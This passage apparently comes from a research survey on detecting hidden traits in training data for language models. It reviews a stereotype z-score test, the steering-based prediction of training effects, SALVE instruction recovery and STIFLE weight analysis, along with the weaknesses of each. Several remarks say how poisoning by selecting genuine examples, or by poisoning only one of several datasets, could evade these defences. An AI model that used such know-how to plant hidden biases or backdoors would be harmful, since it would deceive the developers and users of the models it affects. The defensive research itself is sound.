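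An attacker who works this way selects genuine examples instead of writing new ones. This changes only the proportions of the dataset, so a filter that looks for forgeries won't detect it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) applies a version of the method to ordinary instruction data, keeping 150 of about 50,000 examples for each behaviour. It uses this and other methods to assemble 6,575 datasets with hidden side effects, which researchers could use to test screening methods.

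Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, turned the score into a dataset-level test. They had models write stories and computer code under an instruction that stated a social stereotype, and removed everything that mentioned the group concerned. Training on what remained made other models more biased. To screen a dataset, they average the scores for the suspected stereotype, then do the same for 20 harmless sentences with the same grammar, such as "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable." They then calculate

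z = (average for the stereotype − mean of the 20 control averages) / (standard deviation of the control averages)

and raise an alarm if z is above 3. Suppose the control averages have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002. A stereotype with an average of 0.018 has a z of 4 and sets off the alarm.

| Subject of the stereotype | Biased datasets flagged | Range of z, biased datasets | Neutral runs flagged |
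|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 of 6 | 3.6 to 11.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 5 of 6 | −0.1 to 6.3 | 0 of 3 |
| Poverty | 3 of 6 | −0.8 to 5.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 6 | −0.8 to 3.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 24 | −0.8 to 11.0 | 0 of 12 |

The test flagged nine of the 12 biased story datasets and six of the 12 biased code datasets. Cho and colleagues say that it detects the stereotypes that transfer most strongly, but z is only loosely related to the strength of transfer. One gender dataset raised a model's bias score by 22.3 points and had a z of only 1.2, while a religion dataset that raised the score by 2.4 points had a z of 7.7.

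The twelve neutral runs produced no false alarms, which is encouraging but compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 22%. All twelve used stories, so they don't provide a rate for code. The biased and neutral data also differed in more than the stereotype, because the biased data came from teachers whose safety training the researchers had deliberately weakened, while the neutral data came from ordinary teachers. Weakened safety training alone might raise the score of an offensive sentence relative to sentences about volcanoes. A neutral dataset from a teacher with weakened safety training would have shown whether the test responds to the particular stereotype.

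The defender has to name the suspected trait before running the test, and testing many traits makes false alarms more likely. Cho and colleagues put the false alarm rate at under 0.5% per test, so a defender who ran 1,000 tests on a clean dataset could expect up to five false alarms.

The defender also needs to know which model wrote the data. In the experiments above, each model scored text from its own family. When a model scored neutral text from another family, z reached 6.15, a value that only six of the 24 biased datasets exceeded. The scoring model is the reference here, and an unsuitable one causes false alarms, as a mismatched set of photographs would.

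### Simulating the effect of training

A defender can also try to predict how training on a dataset would change a model without doing the training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run every example in the dataset through the model before training and record its internal state at the last token. They average these states over the dataset, then add a multiple of the average to the model's internal state while it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the answers shift towards pandas, they predict that training on the data would cause the same shift.

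The following results are for Qwen3-14B, an open model, with data that had passed keyword and meaning-based filters.

| Target | Chosen before training | Chosen after training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted a rise in the preference for New York City, which fell. Training on normal data also lowered that preference, to 0.8%, so the fall had little to do with the bias. Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the "best result". If "best" means highest, the method could not have predicted a fall, because a multiple of zero reproduces the untrained model.

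The method takes about 450 seconds of computing on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training. As few as four examples showed the direction of the Reagan effect. However, every example in those datasets carried the bias. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, the trait would contribute a hundredth as much to the average. Wang and colleagues leave mixed datasets to future work. The defender also has to guess the trait to choose the questions.

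### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A defender can search for the instruction that makes the dataset most probable, instead of testing suspected instructions one at a time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that in theory this search recovers the teacher's own instruction, given unlimited, unfiltered data. Any other instruction fits the answers less well, by an amount equal to a KL divergence.

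Nobody can try every possible instruction, so their method, SALVE, takes a detour:

1. Replace the instruction with 128 lists of numbers and adjust them until the untrained model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to state its instructions in words.
3. Build up a readable instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE was tested on number sequences generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with 10,000 sequences per dataset. The instruction it recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven established methods of searching for instructions never did. SALVE often worked even on data that failed to change a student model, so a dataset can contain a trait without passing it on.

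It also worked on real preference data that the researchers had used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select for flattery or malice. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced an instruction from which another model could guess the trait. Randomly chosen data almost always produced generic instructions, which is some evidence that false alarms would be rare.

Recovered instructions can include made-up content, such as a digression about carbohydrates. A single instruction may also describe only the most prominent feature of a dataset, which may not be the harmful one. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to have a hidden effect, though some also contained unrelated data.

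A defender who has several datasets from the same teacher can use what the datasets have in common. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting weight changes. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the change that is most consistent across the datasets.

It relies on three assumptions:

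- The trait affects every weight update in the same direction, and more evenly than any useful skill does.
- The strength of the trait doesn't rise or fall with the skills that a dataset teaches.
- What is peculiar to each task cancels out in the average over tasks.

Let Δ̄ be the average of the weight updates and S their covariance matrix. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. When the trait and the skills vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 on average, with a variance of 0.01, and a skill changes them by 5, with a variance of 4. The average update points mostly towards the skill. After the division, the trait component is 100 and the skill component is 1.25, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. Spectral methods look for directions with unusually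 high variance, whereas STIFLE favours directions where the variance is low relative to the average change.

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences in ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names, computer code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine, then removed some or all of it from the weight update for that task. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance wherever they measured it, which they didn't do for code.

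To find out what the trait is, the defender exaggerates the change in the model's weights instead. In the reported example, a model whose weights had moved far enough in that direction began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. By then it was much worse at its task, and a larger change made it produce gibberish.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to inspect the result before treating it as an alarm. In the main experiments, the researchers looked for traits only where they had planted them, so the results give no false positive rate. They used one model with 7 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, and gave each teacher the same instruction for every task. An attacker who poisoned only one of the datasets would violate the first assumption. A backdoor might too, because its behaviour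 appears only in response to a trigger. Egan and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a backdoor.
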